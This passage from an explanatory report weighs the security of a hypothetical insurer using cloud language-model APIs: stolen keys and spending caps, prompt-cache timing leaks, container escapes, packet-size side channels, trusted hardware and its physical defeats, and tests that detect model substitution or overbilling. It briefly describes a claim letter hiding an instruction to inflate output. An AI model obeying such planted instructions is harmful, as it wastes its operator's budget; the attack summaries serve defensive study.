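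An attacker can also raise the insurer's bill without stealing anything. Suppose the provider charges £2 per million input tokens and £10 per million output tokens. An ordinary claim letter and the insurer's instruction total 2,000 tokens, and the model answers in 200.

| Claim | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letter | 2,000 | 200 | £0.006 |
| Letter with 300 pages of irrelevant attachments | 152,000 | 200 | £0.306 |
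| Letter with a hidden instruction to write a very long answer | 2,000 | 30,000 | £0.304 |

Both hostile letters cost about 50 times as much as the ordinary one. The attacker gains no money from this but may be able to exhaust the insurer's budget or usage limit and stop it from scoring other claims. According to Google's report, people have also misused companies' customer-service chatbots to get free work, such as writing code.

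The insurer can set a maximum length for each answer, since a score and a few reasons never need 30,000 tokens. It can also send any claim longer than, say, 20 pages to a person. Limiting the number of claims per broker helps too. All these limits are in the insurer's own application, so they don't affect a thief who uses the insurer's key to send requests straight to the provider.

### What a spending cap saves

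The provider can enforce a spending cap on every request made with the key, whoever makes it. Suppose the insurer scores 2,000 letters each weekday at the prices above, which costs £12 a day and about £250 a month. At 6 pm on a Friday, with £200 spent so far that month, a thief starts using its key. Each of the thief's requests has 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, so it costs

(20,000 × £2 + 2,000 × £10) ÷ 1,000,000 = £0.06

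The thief's customers make 50,000 requests an hour, which costs £3,000. This rate is slightly lower than in the Jet Night case. Nobody at the insurer looks at the account until 9 am on Monday, 63 hours later.

| Arrangement | Cost of the theft | Effect on the insurer's claims |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | £189,000 | Scoring may continue |
| Email warning at £600, which nobody reads until Monday | £189,000 | Scoring may continue |
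| Monthly cap of £600 | £400 | Scoring stops until the insurer replaces the key and raises the cap |
| Daily cap of £30 | £108 | Scoring stops on Monday, because the thief uses that day's allowance just after midnight |

The monthly cap stops the thief after eight minutes, but it also stops the insurer, which now needs the fallback it prepared for a missing score. The insurer could reduce this disruption by using separate keys, each with its own cap, for claims, testing and other departments. Claims would then be unaffected if someone stole a developer's test key.

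A cap saves this much only if the provider rejects requests once the customer reaches it. Some cloud budgets only send a warning. Others may rely on out-of-date spending totals. If the total is an hour behind, this thief can spend another £3,000 before the cap takes effect. The insurer can test this by setting a £1 cap on a spare key and trying to exceed it.

OpenCode, a coding tool, stored its users' keys for several AI providers. On 16 October 2026, attackers broke into the service that managed those keys. Users reported unauthorised charges ranging from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). OpenCode described the incident as an attempt at large-scale distillation, so the attackers may not have planned to resell the access. Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security-testing company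 BreachLock, advises customers to use a separate key for each project and set spending caps with each provider.

### Is data safer with a specialist?

Customers' mistakes give some support to Microsoft's argument for outsourcing, which is that a large provider can patch and monitor its servers better than an overstretched customer can. Wiz tested 3,074 LiteLLM gateways that organisations had left open to the internet, and 294 accepted the example administrator key, as The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234"* (2026) reports. The thousands of open Ollama servers described earlier suggest the same lack of care. Even in the Fireworks case, some of the weaknesses were the customers' own, such as the credentials in Cursor's traces.

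The opposing argument is that a provider with thousands of customers is a much more attractive target than any one of them. A criminal might not spend three months trying to get into a medium-sized insurer, but might well do so to reach 10,000 companies at once. Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building or hosting AI applications that reported security incidents between the start of October and early November 2026. Many of the attackers looked for environment variables in which customers kept keys. *Security Disclosure* (Allam, 2026) reports that an attacker read the environment variables of some Trigger.dev customers. In July, intruders had reached internal datasets and service credentials at Hugging Face. Wiz found no flaw common to the 14 incidents and not enough evidence to blame one group for them all.

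Both arguments can be correct, because a provider may be harder to break into and still attract many more attempts. The insurer needs to compare its own risk under each arrangement. It keeps a claims database either way, so the risk of theft from that database is the same and drops out of the comparison. Over a year, let

- s be the chance that an intruder steals claims from a model server the insurer runs itself;
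- p be the chance that an intruder breaks into the provider;
- f be the chance that such an intruder gets this particular customer's data;
- k be the chance that a thief gets the data through the insurer's own account with the provider.

As long as these chances are small, using the provider is safer if

p × f + k < s

Suppose s is 2%, p is 20% and k is 0.5%. If an intruder at the provider gets the data of one customer in twenty, f is 5% and the insurer's risk is 1.5%, so the provider is safer even though intruders break into it far more often. If the intruder gets the data of one customer in five, the insurer's risk rises to 4.5% and it would do better to run its own server. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published good estimates of the real ones.

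The recent incidents don't provide these figures. Fireworks said that the intruders affected a "limited number" of accounts without saying how many, so outsiders can't calculate f. Wiz's count of 14 platforms would be more useful with the number of similar platforms that had no incident. Wiz found 294 badly configured gateways but did not show that thieves had used all of them. Companies that run their own models may also miss thefts that a provider would detect, or have no reason to announce them, which would make self-hosting look safer than it is.

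To settle the question, researchers would need several years of records showing how often providers' customers and comparable companies that run their own models lost data, how much each group lost and how long intruders went unnoticed. Cyber insurers may be best placed to collect these records, because they could ask every policyholder the same questions and see who later makes a claim.

Without those figures, the insurer can still affect f through what it leaves with the provider. An intruder will find little of value from this customer if the insurer sends one letter at a time under zero data retention and gives the provider no keys to the insurer's systems. But the intruder could take ten years of claims at once if the insurer uploads them for fine-tuning and forgets to delete them.

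## Who else can see data sent to a cloud model?

Even if the insurer gives the provider no keys and the provider keeps no records, others may learn something about a claim letter while the model is processing it, without needing a stolen password. Another tenant may be using the same machine, and someone on the network can watch the encrypted traffic. The provider itself has to decrypt the letter before its model can process it.

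### How a fast answer can reveal another tenant's prompt

Before a language model writes anything, it calculates intermediate numbers for each token of the prompt. These numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two prompts begin with the same text, the provider can calculate the numbers for the shared beginning once, keep them in memory and reuse them. This practice, called *prompt caching*, saves time and money, and it suits the insurer, whose requests all begin with the same instruction. Anthropic's developer page *Prompt caching* lists the price of input to Claude Opus 5.5 as $4 per million tokens, or $0.20 per million if they are already in the cache.

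The time saved can also reveal what is in the cache. If a provider keeps one cache for all its tenants, an attacker can check whether someone else recently sent a particular text by sending the same text and timing the first token of the answer. If it arrives unusually fast, the text was probably already in the cache.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for caches shared between accounts in September and October 2024. From one account, they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else would have sent by chance. They then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from another account and timed the response. They compared 250 of these timings with 250 for entirely new prompts, and counted a difference as evidence of caching only if there was less than a one in 100 million chance of seeing a difference that large without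 a cache. Each test cost less than $9.

Researchers found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between customers. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure were among the seven, but only for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that software can use for searching. OpenAI's chat model shared its cache only within each customer's organisation, as its documentation said.

Gu and colleagues told the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the researchers published. Fireworks, another of the seven, had separated its customers' caches by late 2025, when a different researcher tested it. Anthropic promises in *Prompt Caching (beta)* that different organisations never share caches, and the 2024 audit found no sharing between organisations there. Google Cloud makes a similar promise in *Prompt caching* for each customer's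 project when it runs Anthropic's models. Sharing within an organisation can still matter if the insurer's claims and personnel departments use the same account, because staff in one could test guesses about the other's prompts.

### Confirming a guess and reading a letter

With a shared cache, an attacker can confirm a guess fairly easily, but recovering an unknown prompt is much harder. In principle, the attacker could try every possible first word, see which one is in the cache, and repeat this for the next word. Gu and colleagues could not make this work in practice. They could not reliably detect one additional cached token, and a single mistake makes every later guess fail, because the cache matches only identical beginnings. The attacker also can't repeat a measurement to check it, since the first attempt puts the guess in the cache.

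Attacks have worked better in more favourable conditions. Zhou and colleagues describe PromptPeek, which reconstructs other users' prompts token by token on vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source programs for running language models. It uses both the cache and the order in which these programs schedule requests. Another attack, by Gu and colleagues, worked in a simulation but needed more than 200 measurements per token and a way to clear the cache between measurements.

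Forms are probably more exposed than free text. If the insurer's prompt always contains its instruction followed by "Policyholder:" and a name, an attacker who has obtained the instruction only has to try names. The attacker also has to act before the cached data expires. Anthropic, for example, keeps it for five minutes after its last use unless the customer pays for an hour.

The insurer can protect itself by starting its instruction with a long random string that it keeps secret. Its own requests would still share a beginning and get the discount, but no other tenant could send a matching prompt. The protection would fail if a broker got the model to print the instruction, so the insurer should change the string from time to time.

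A provider can stop the leak completely by giving every user a separate cache, as Gu and colleagues recommend, but it must then process the same text again for each user who sends it. SafeKV, a system described by Zhou and colleagues, shares only the cached text that it classifies as harmless. In tests, it blocked over 94% of timing attacks and processed up to 2.66 times as many requests as a system with separate caches. However, nobody has tested its classifier against an attacker who adapts to it.

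### Gateways that merge their customers

Separate caches protect the insurer only if the provider can tell the insurer apart from other customers. A gateway, which is a service that passes requests to many providers, may use one account with each provider for all its users. The provider then treats those users as a single customer.

In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested this with OpenRouter, a popular gateway, in November and December 2025, using one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. For each arrangement, he sent a random prompt from one account and a prompt with the same beginning from another, 250 times.

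| How the two accounts reached the provider | Groq | Fireworks | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | No sharing found | No sharing found | No sharing found |
| Through OpenRouter's own accounts | Sharing on every request | Sharing, shown by timing | Sharing on 4.8% of requests |
| Through OpenRouter, with each customer's own provider key | No sharing found | No sharing found | No sharing found |

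Fahey could often use the number of cached tokens instead of timing responses. Groq and OpenAI include this number in each response so that customers can check their bills, and OpenRouter passed it on. With Groq, the token counts showed the sharing, which the timings alone would not have shown.

An exact count also removes timing noise, one of the obstacles Gu and colleagues faced. An attacker's own guesses would still enter the cache. Fahey did not try to reconstruct anybody's prompt. OpenRouter acknowledged his report and asked to see his code. He invited the company's team to view it but received no further reply.

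If the insurer uses a gateway, it can open its own account with each provider and give the gateway the keys to those accounts. The insurer would give up some of the convenience and possibly a lower price. Someone could also steal the keys from the gateway.

### Breaking out of a rented container

Some AI platforms also run software that their customers upload. They usually put each customer's software in a *container*, which is meant to isolate it from everything else on the machine. If the container has a flaw, one customer may be able to reach other customers' data directly, without inferring anything from timing.

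Wiz found several such flaws by signing up as an ordinary customer. In early 2024 it uploaded a malicious pickle file to Hugging Face, whose servers ran the code hidden in it. From there, Wiz obtained permissions in the group of machines that also served other customers. At Replicate, another hosting company, Wiz uploaded a malicious container and found that it shared a network connection with a system that passed customers' requests to models. An attacker could have used that connection to read or change other customers' prompts and results. Both companies fixed the problems, and Wiz did not report that anyone else had exploited them.

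In July 2025 Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which lets containers use the company's AI chips. An attacker could take control of the whole machine with a malicious container whose build file was only three lines long. Many AI cloud services relied on the toolkit, so the flaw could have exposed customers of several providers until each provider installed Nvidia's patch.

The insurer in version C uploads only text, but it may share machines with customers who upload programs. It can ask the provider whether those programs run on the same hardware that processes its text and, if so, whether each customer gets a separate virtual machine. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so an attacker who escapes from a container inside it must still break out of the virtual machine. Some providers rent dedicated machines at a higher price.

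### What packet sizes reveal

The insurer's requests and the provider's answers travel over the internet under TLS, the encryption that protects most websites. An internet company or somebody on the same office Wi-Fi can copy the traffic but can't read it. They can still estimate the size of each message, because TLS adds only a constant amount, and see when it was sent.

This matters for language models because many of them *stream* their answers, which means sending each token as soon as it is ready. If every token travels in its own packet, an eavesdropper can work out the tokens' lengths from the packet sizes. For example, if each word is one token and includes any space before it, the tokens in "Your claim is approved" have lengths 4, 6, 3 and 9. "Your claim is rejected" has the same lengths, so an eavesdropper can't tell which answer was sent from this sentence alone. The next sentence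 may help, because an approval is more likely to continue with a payment date.

In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to make such guesses. It turned sequences of token lengths into text, using earlier sentences to narrow down later ones. They also trained it on the target assistant's usual style, since assistants reuse many phrases. On traffic from ChatGPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot, they accurately reconstructed 29% of the answers and worked out the topic of 55%.

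Cloudflare, which hosts models, responded by adding a string of random length to each token it sent. Some other companies already sent several tokens in each packet, probably to reduce the number of messages. Both measures hide the lengths of individual tokens, but packet sizes and timing still form a pattern.

### Whisper Leak

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft studied how much the size and timing of encrypted messages reveal about the topic of a conversation. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They recorded only the sizes of the encrypted messages and the gaps between them, and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations. They then tested the classifiers on versions of the question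 that were not in the training data.

An eavesdropper looking for a rare topic has to avoid false alarms. Suppose there is one conversation about money laundering for every 10,000 others. If the classifier catches a share r of the target conversations and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the proportion of its alarms that are correct is

r ÷ (r + 10,000 × f)

Even if the classifier catches half of the target conversations and flags only 0.1% of the others, fewer than 5% of the conversations it flags will be targets.

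McDonald and Bar Or estimated that for 17 of the 28 models, an eavesdropper could identify between 5% and 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. For eight of those models, the eavesdropper could identify half of them. The attack worked poorly on Amazon's Nova models and on two of Google's Gemini models that sent about 55 tokens at a time.

These estimates are less certain than they look. For several models, the proportion of correct alarms falls from 100% to 10.5% when the eavesdropper tries to catch half of the target conversations. According to the formula, one false alarm in about 2,340 innocent conversations would produce the 10.5% figure. The 100% figures probably mean that there were no false alarms in a test of roughly that size, which is too small to show what would happen with 10,000 conversations. McDonald and Bar Or also warn that the figures are projections and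 that real traffic is more varied. But an eavesdropper might do better by collecting more training data, which improved the attack in their tests, or by watching the same person for weeks.

Researchers tested three fixes on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect. The scores measure how well the attack separates target conversations from the rest, and 100% is perfect separation.

| Fix | Score without it | Score with it | Main cost |
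|---|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger messages |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | The answer appears in bursts |
| Send fake messages among the real ones | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much traffic |

Sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for the other models in that test. McDonald and Bar Or think the attack is probably impractical with current techniques once a provider adds random text. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or did not answer. The main results predate these fixes, so they don't show how exposed the same services are now.

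Data can also leak through *speculative decoding*, which speeds up a model by having a faster method guess the next few tokens and the main model check them all at once. Predictable text then arrives in larger bursts than surprising text. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes research in which an eavesdropper used these bursts to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. Accuracy was above 75% for all four versions of speculative decoding, compared with 2% for random guessing. When the model chose its words more randomly, accuracy ranged from 24% to almost 100%. The insurer's real letters would be harder to identify because they do not come from a list of 50.

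The insurer can avoid most of these leaks by turning streaming off, since its software needs only the finished score and reasons. An eavesdropper would still see the total size of the answer and how long it took, and a long answer might suggest a suspicious claim. The insurer can reveal less by always asking for the same number of reasons. A chatbot for claimants is harder to protect because people expect to see the answer appear as the model writes it, so the insurer has to ask which fixes the provider uses.

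### Processing a letter that the provider cannot read

The provider has the whole letter. Even with zero data retention, an administrator with enough access could copy it while the model is running. Sending an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, doesn't help. Zhou and colleagues cite research that recovered something close to the original wording from embeddings, including some from commercial services. A company that stores embeddings of the insurer's letters so that staff can search them should therefore get the same scrutiny as one that stores the letters.

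A trusted execution environment (TEE) can hide a vendor's weights from a buyer, and it can also hide the letter from the provider's staff. The processor isolates and encrypts an area of memory, so an administrator who controls the rest of the machine sees only scrambled data. But the insurer can't see the machine, and a dishonest provider could claim to have a TEE while running ordinary software. The insurer can check the provider's claim through *remote attestation*, which usually works as follows.

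1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and publishes what others need to verify its signatures.
2. When the TEE starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software loaded into it.
3. The software in the TEE creates an encryption key. The half that decrypts never leaves the TEE.
4. The insurer's software sends a random number. The chip signs a report that contains this number, the hash and the other half of the encryption key.
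5. The insurer's software verifies the signature and checks that the hash belongs to software it trusts. The random number shows that the report is new.
6. The insurer's software encrypts the letter with the key from the report, so only the TEE can read it.

A large language model also needs a graphics chip, which must provide its own report and exchange encrypted data with the main processor. On Nvidia's Hopper chips, this protection slowed most language-model requests by less than 7%, according to a benchmark that Zhou and colleagues cite. The slowdown almost disappeared with larger models and longer texts. If the insurer normally waits three seconds for a score, a 7% slowdown would add about 0.2 seconds.

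Attestation shows which software is running but not whether that software keeps data private. If the approved program wrote every letter to a log, the attestation report would still be valid, so somebody has to inspect the program. Apple publishes the server software for inspection in Private Cloud Compute, its service for requests that are too demanding for its devices to handle themselves. It also records the hash of each version in a public log that it can't alter unnoticed. An iPhone encrypts its request only for servers that can prove they are running a version from the log. The servers keep no data after answering, and Apple has built them without the tools that administrators normally use to look inside a running machine.

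Few buyers can get this protection from an ordinary model API, because the provider has to build it. Some cloud companies rent out machines with confidential computing on Nvidia's chips, and the insurer could run an open-weight model on one of them as an in-house model. The trusted execution environment (TEE) would protect the insurer only from the company that owns the machine.

A TEE also doesn't automatically stop leaks to other observers. If the provider runs a shared prompt cache inside it, other tenants could still time the answers. Zhou and colleagues found no study that tested this combination. Running the model in a TEE doesn't change the packet sizes an observer sees, either.

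### Attacks with a screwdriver

In autumn 2025, three research teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat several widely used trusted execution environments. They placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and a memory module, where it could observe or redirect the encrypted data passing between them. The board for one attack, Battering RAM, cost about $50. The other two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, each needed less than $1,000 of equipment.

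WireTap and TEE.fail exploited the way the processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same scrambled result. By recording these results while the chip used a secret key, the researchers could work out the key. They recovered keys that Intel's chips use to sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can forge a report for a machine that has no protection, and the insurer's check in step 5 will succeed. TEE.fail showed that this could also undermine attestation for Nvidia's graphics chips.

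Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed these products to stop physical attacks. That is reasonable for many uses, since a remote attacker can't install a circuit board. But the insurer wanted a TEE to protect it from the provider, which has physical access to the servers. Attestation still makes spying considerably harder for an employee, who would need access to the right server and time to open it. It is much weaker protection if the provider itself decides to cheat or a government orders it to cooperate.

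Apple tries to limit the damage from a compromised server by sending requests through another company's relay, which hides where each one came from. An attacker who had tampered with one server would then struggle to steer a particular person's requests to it. The insurer can get some of this benefit by removing its name from prompts, though the provider would still know whose account they came from.

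### Calculating with encrypted data

Cryptographers have developed ways for a provider to run a model without giving any machine access to the readable text. In *homomorphic encryption*, the provider calculates with encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result that only the customer can decrypt. In *secure multi-party computation*, several parties each hold a piece of the data that is meaningless on its own, and they calculate the result together.

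Suppose a model multiplies a number from a claim, 7, by a weight of 3. The insurer picks a random number, 52, and sends it to one server, then sends 7 − 52 = −45 to another. The first server calculates 3 × 52 = 156 and the second calculates 3 × (−45) = −135. The insurer adds the results and gets 21, which is 3 × 7. Neither server can recover the 7, provided the random numbers come from a suitable range and the servers don't share the numbers they receive. More elaborate versions also hide the weights.

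Multiplication by a fixed weight and addition are easy to divide in this way. A language model also has many steps that are harder to divide, such as turning scores into probabilities, and for these the servers have to exchange messages repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues report that PUMA, the first such system to run a model with 7 billion weights, took about five minutes to produce each token. At that speed, a 200-token answer about one claim would take almost 17 hours. PUMA used three servers and assumed all of them would follow the rules. Of the eight such systems Zhou and colleagues examined, only two had run a model of that size, which is small by current standards.

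The amount of computation needed to run a model on encrypted data depends on the model's size. The insurer's own fraud classifier has a few hundred weights and needs only a tiny fraction of the calculations a language model does, so a supplier could plausibly run a classifier like it on encrypted claims at an acceptable speed. Running language models this way is still a research topic.

### Removing sensitive words

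Zhou and colleagues assessed 50 defences, 20 of which protect a customer from the provider. Ten of those 20 need the provider's help because they use cryptography or special hardware. A customer can use only six of the 20 alone. Five of the six change the text before it leaves the customer's computers. The sixth is a statistical test of which model is answering, and it does not hide the text the customer sends.

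The simplest approach is to replace names with codes and put the names back when the answer arrives. Hide-and-Seek, one of the five, does this with a small model on the customer's own machine. The insurer should use the same code for the same garage in every letter, or the cloud model can't detect that one garage appears in six claims. The table shows how this might work on an invented letter.

| In the letter | What the insurer sends | What a reader could still infer |
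|---|---|---|
| Maria Keller | Claimant 1 | Nothing from the code itself |
| head teacher at St Anne's in Ambleby | head teacher at a village school | One of a limited number of people |
| the bus hit Mill Bridge on 3 March | a bus hit a bridge in early March | The exact accident, from a local newspaper |
| I was weak after chemotherapy | the same words, since they explain her fall | She has had cancer |

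Someone who combined the second and third rows could probably find her name and so learn of her illness. Language models make such inferences cheaper. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which models inferred people's location and income from ordinary writing with high accuracy, at much lower cost than human analysts.

Two of the other schemes, SANTEXT+ and CusText, replace words at random under a form of differential privacy. The software measures the distance d between two words, which is small if they have similar meanings. For a word x, it chooses a replacement y with a probability proportional to

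e^(−ε × d(x, y) ÷ 2)

so close substitutes are more likely than distant ones. A smaller ε spreads the choice more widely and gives more privacy. The next table applies this rule to the word "whiplash", with invented distances and only four possible replacements.

| Replacement | Distance | Probability if ε = 2 | Probability if ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| whiplash | 0 | 66% | 38% |
| sprain | 1 | 24% | 30% |
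| fracture | 2 | 9% | 23% |
| theft | 6 | 0.2% | 9% |

The provider usually receives the real word when ε is 2. At 0.5, the provider is much less certain what the claimant wrote, but the software changes nearly one injury in ten to a theft. A model looking for inconsistencies would then find many that the software had introduced. The guarantee also covers only one word at a time. If "neck", "rear-ended" and "physiotherapist" remain elsewhere in the letter, the provider can guess the original word.

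The remaining two schemes, InferDPT and CoGenesis, divide the work between the cloud model and a smaller local one. InferDPT sends the cloud model an altered prompt and has the local model repair the answer, while CoGenesis keeps the sensitive details on the customer's machine. The insurer could similarly have a local model turn each letter into a short list of facts, such as the type of damage, the amount and how many days passed before the claim. The cloud model would never receive any mention of the chemotherapy or the school, but it would also miss any clue in the wording, such as a sentence that appears in twelve other claimants' letters. The insurer would also have to run and secure the local model.

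## Is the cloud model the one that was bought, and will it stay available?

Removing details from a claim letter limits what the provider learns, but the insurer still has to rely on the score it returns. The insurer chose a particular model at a published price and tested it before using its scores to decide which claims to pay. The provider might run a different model, charge for more tokens than it used, or later change the chosen model or stop offering it.

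### What the provider owes its customer

Zhou and colleagues define service integrity by two conditions that must hold for every request x:

D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε

c(x) = π(τ(x))

M* is the model the customer contracted for, and S is whatever the provider actually runs. A language model usually chooses its tokens partly at random, so the same request can produce many different answers. M*(x) is the set of answers M* might give to a request x, with the probability of each, and S(x) is the same for S. D measures the distance between M*(x) and S(x). The *model condition* requires this distance to be at most ε, a small allowance set in the contract.

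The *billing condition* is that the amount charged, c(x), equals the price that the published pricing formula, π, gives for the number of tokens the service really used, τ(x).

A customer who looks at one answer at a time can't check either condition. Suppose the contracted model labels a certain letter "suspicious" 90% of the time and a cheaper model does so 30% of the time. If the answer is "clear", the insurer may have received an unusual answer from the contracted model or a typical answer from the cheaper one.

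The bill is hard to check because many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for these reasoning tokens but often don't show them. Zhou and colleagues report that reasoning tokens often outnumber the answer's tokens by more than ten to one. Suppose the insurer pays £10 per million output tokens, and the model uses 3,000 hidden tokens and 200 visible ones on a letter. If the provider reported 3,500 hidden tokens, the insurer would pay half a penny too much. At 2,000 letters each weekday, the overcharge would come to about £2,600 a year, and the insurer couldn't detect it from the answers.

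A provider could also make the model generate unnecessary hidden tokens and still count every token correctly. This would satisfy the billing condition but could violate the model condition, which covers hidden tokens as well as visible ones.

Meters can also be wrong by accident. Malik's *OpenAI Says Billing Error Let Users Get More Usage* reports that in late November 2026 OpenAI admitted undercounting subscribers' use of two new models. After the correction, subscribers reached their limits 40% faster on one model and 25% faster on the other. OpenAI did not charge them for the difference. The error favoured customers, but they would probably have found an error against them just as hard to prove.

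### Innocent and dishonest differences

Two honest providers can run the same weights and still get slightly different results. Computers round the result of each calculation, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added, and that order can vary with the chip or batch size. This usually has no visible effect. But if two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that token. The allowance ε accounts for these differences.

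*Quantisation*, which means storing each weight with less precision, such as by rounding 0.7183 to 0.7, can cause larger differences. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the provider needs fewer chips to run the 4-bit version. Its answers may be nearly as good or noticeably worse. Quantisation is a normal way to save money, but it becomes a problem for customers when the provider doesn't tell them about it.

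Providers also make mistakes, such as implementing a setting incorrectly, and they make choices that they rarely document. *API-TAIL* (2026), which proposes a method for detecting substitution, lists several of these choices, including how randomly the model picks its words, how strongly the software discourages repetition, and whether the provider adds its own instruction to each prompt. Some providers may also run a cheaper model under the name of a more expensive one.

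If its fraud scores get worse, the insurer loses the same amount of money whatever the cause. But it would report a software error and wait for the repair, and it should leave a provider that cheats.

### Audits of real services

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, checked nine commercial providers that hosted four of Meta's Llama models. Meta had published the weights, so the researchers could run the genuine models themselves and compare the answers. They tested 31 endpoints, each of which is the address where one provider offers one model. In summer 2024, 11 of the 31 gave answers that differed from the genuine model's by more than chance would explain. For some, the difference was larger than if the provider had substituted an entirely different model.

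If the researchers used the same 5% false-alarm rate as in their simulations, chance would account for only one or two of the 11. But the test can't show what caused a difference, so the result doesn't mean that 11 endpoints were run dishonestly. The result is also two years old, and the models and the software that runs them have changed since.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, using four sets of questions. One service's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both gave different answers from OpenAI's own versions on competition mathematics and on science questions. The results broadly agreed with those from LLMmap, the method for identifying models from their answers. This is good evidence against some resellers, but we can infer little from it about whether established hosts have improved since 2024.

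### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao and colleagues use a *two-sample test*, which estimates how often two sets of answers from the same source would differ by at least as much as the two sets being compared. Suppose the insurer rents an open-weight model from a provider and suspects that the provider has substituted something else. The insurer can run the published weights on another machine for an afternoon and proceed as follows.

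1. It sends the same letter ten times to its own copy and ten times to the provider, with the same settings.
2. It compares the answers in pairs and counts how often the two in a pair match.
3. It calculates how much more often answers match within a set than between sets.
4. It mixes all twenty answers together, deals them at random into two new sets of ten, and repeats the calculation. It does this thousands of times.
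5. It checks how often the random sets differ by at least as much as the real ones.

The table shows an invented result in which each answer is a single word.

| Answers compared | "Suspicious" | "Clear" | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the insurer's own set | 9 | 1 | 36 of 45 (80%) |
| Within the provider's set | 3 | 7 | 24 of 45 (53%) |
| One from each set | – | – | 34 of 100 (34%) |

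On average, 67% of pairs match within the sets and 34% match between them. These percentages should be similar if both sets came from the same model. Random dealing produces a gap at least this large only about 2% of the time, so the insurer has fairly good evidence that the models differ. If the provider had answered "suspicious" five times instead of three, random dealing would produce as large a gap 14% of the time, and the insurer should not accuse anyone.

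Real answers are longer and rarely match exactly. Gao and colleagues therefore count the positions at which two answers have the same token. "The rear bumper is dented" and "The rear door is dented" match in four of five positions, if each word is one token. The researchers also use many prompts, because a substitute might behave identically on one letter and differently on others.

### How often the test succeeds

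A test's *power* is its chance of detecting a real difference. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantisation and watermarks (hidden patterns that mark text as machine-written), so it would miss a typical change about one time in four. It was much less likely to detect the mildest quantisation, which stores weights at 16 bits instead of 32, though a difference that small may not matter to a customer.

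The test detected nearly every swap between unrelated models, but its power was only about 75% for two pairs of Llama models. One pair was a 70-billion-weight model and its 8-billion-weight sibling, and a provider that wanted to save money discreetly might well substitute the smaller model.

Each audit of a commercial endpoint cost less than $1, so the insurer could afford weekly audits. At a 5% false-alarm rate, however, weekly audits of an honest provider would produce two or three false alarms a year. The insurer should repeat a failed audit with new prompts before complaining to the provider.

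### How a dishonest provider could pass

A provider can substitute a cheaper model on only some requests. If it did so on one request in ten, the share of "suspicious" answers in the example would fall from 90% to 84%. The insurer would need nearly 500 answers from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. *API-TAIL* calls occasional substitution the hard case for auditors, since the provider saves money while most answers remain genuine.

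A provider that notices unusual test prompts can also trick the audit by sending just those prompts to the genuine model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) explains. The insurer can make this harder by testing with invented claim letters that look like its normal traffic and by spreading them over several days.

In a long conversation, a reseller could begin with the genuine model and switch to another later. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) warns that keeping the genuine model's earlier replies in the conversation could help hide the switch. This matters little for the insurer's letters, since each is a separate request, but it could affect brokers who question the model at length.

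### Closed models and bills

The test needs answers from the genuine model for comparison. If the insurer buys a closed model through a reseller, it can get them from the developer's own API. If it already buys from the developer, it has no independent source. It can save some answers today and compare them with next month's, but this only shows whether the model has changed, not whether it was the advertised one to begin with.

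Many other checks of a model's identity require access to the machine's internals or a provider that reports honestly. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tries to avoid needing either by analysing the short reasoning summaries that some services return.

Comparing answers cannot verify a bill either, because a provider can run the right model and still overstate the number of hidden tokens. Zhou and colleagues describe three systems that could help if a provider adopted them. CoIn lets the customer check the number of hidden tokens and whether the hidden text is relevant, and it detected up to 94.7% of attempts to cheat. TOPLOC records fingerprints of the model's intermediate calculations, which a verifier can use to detect a different model or a lower precision. zkLLM produces a mathematical proof that the provider ran the promised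 model, without revealing the weights. Each proof takes up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights, so the insurer could ask for proofs on a few random letters but not on 2,000 a day. Remote attestation could also identify the software, subject to the weaknesses already described.

### When the provider updates the model

An honest provider may also replace a model with a better one, which can cause trouble because the insurer's tests apply only to the version it tested. Suppose the insurer pays claims that score below 20 without review. A new version ranks the claims in the same order but scores each one 10 points lower. It is as good as the old version at telling honest claims from false ones, but the insurer now pays claims without review that used to score between 20 and 29.

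Some providers give each version a dated name and also offer a general name that always points to the newest version. *Version pinning* means requesting the model by its dated name, so it changes only when the customer chooses. The insurer should record the version with every score, since it may have to explain a decision a year later.

Pinning a version works only until the provider retires it. The insurer has to move to another version by then, with enough time beforehand to test the replacement and adjust its thresholds. It should put the retirement date in its calendar on the day it starts using a version.

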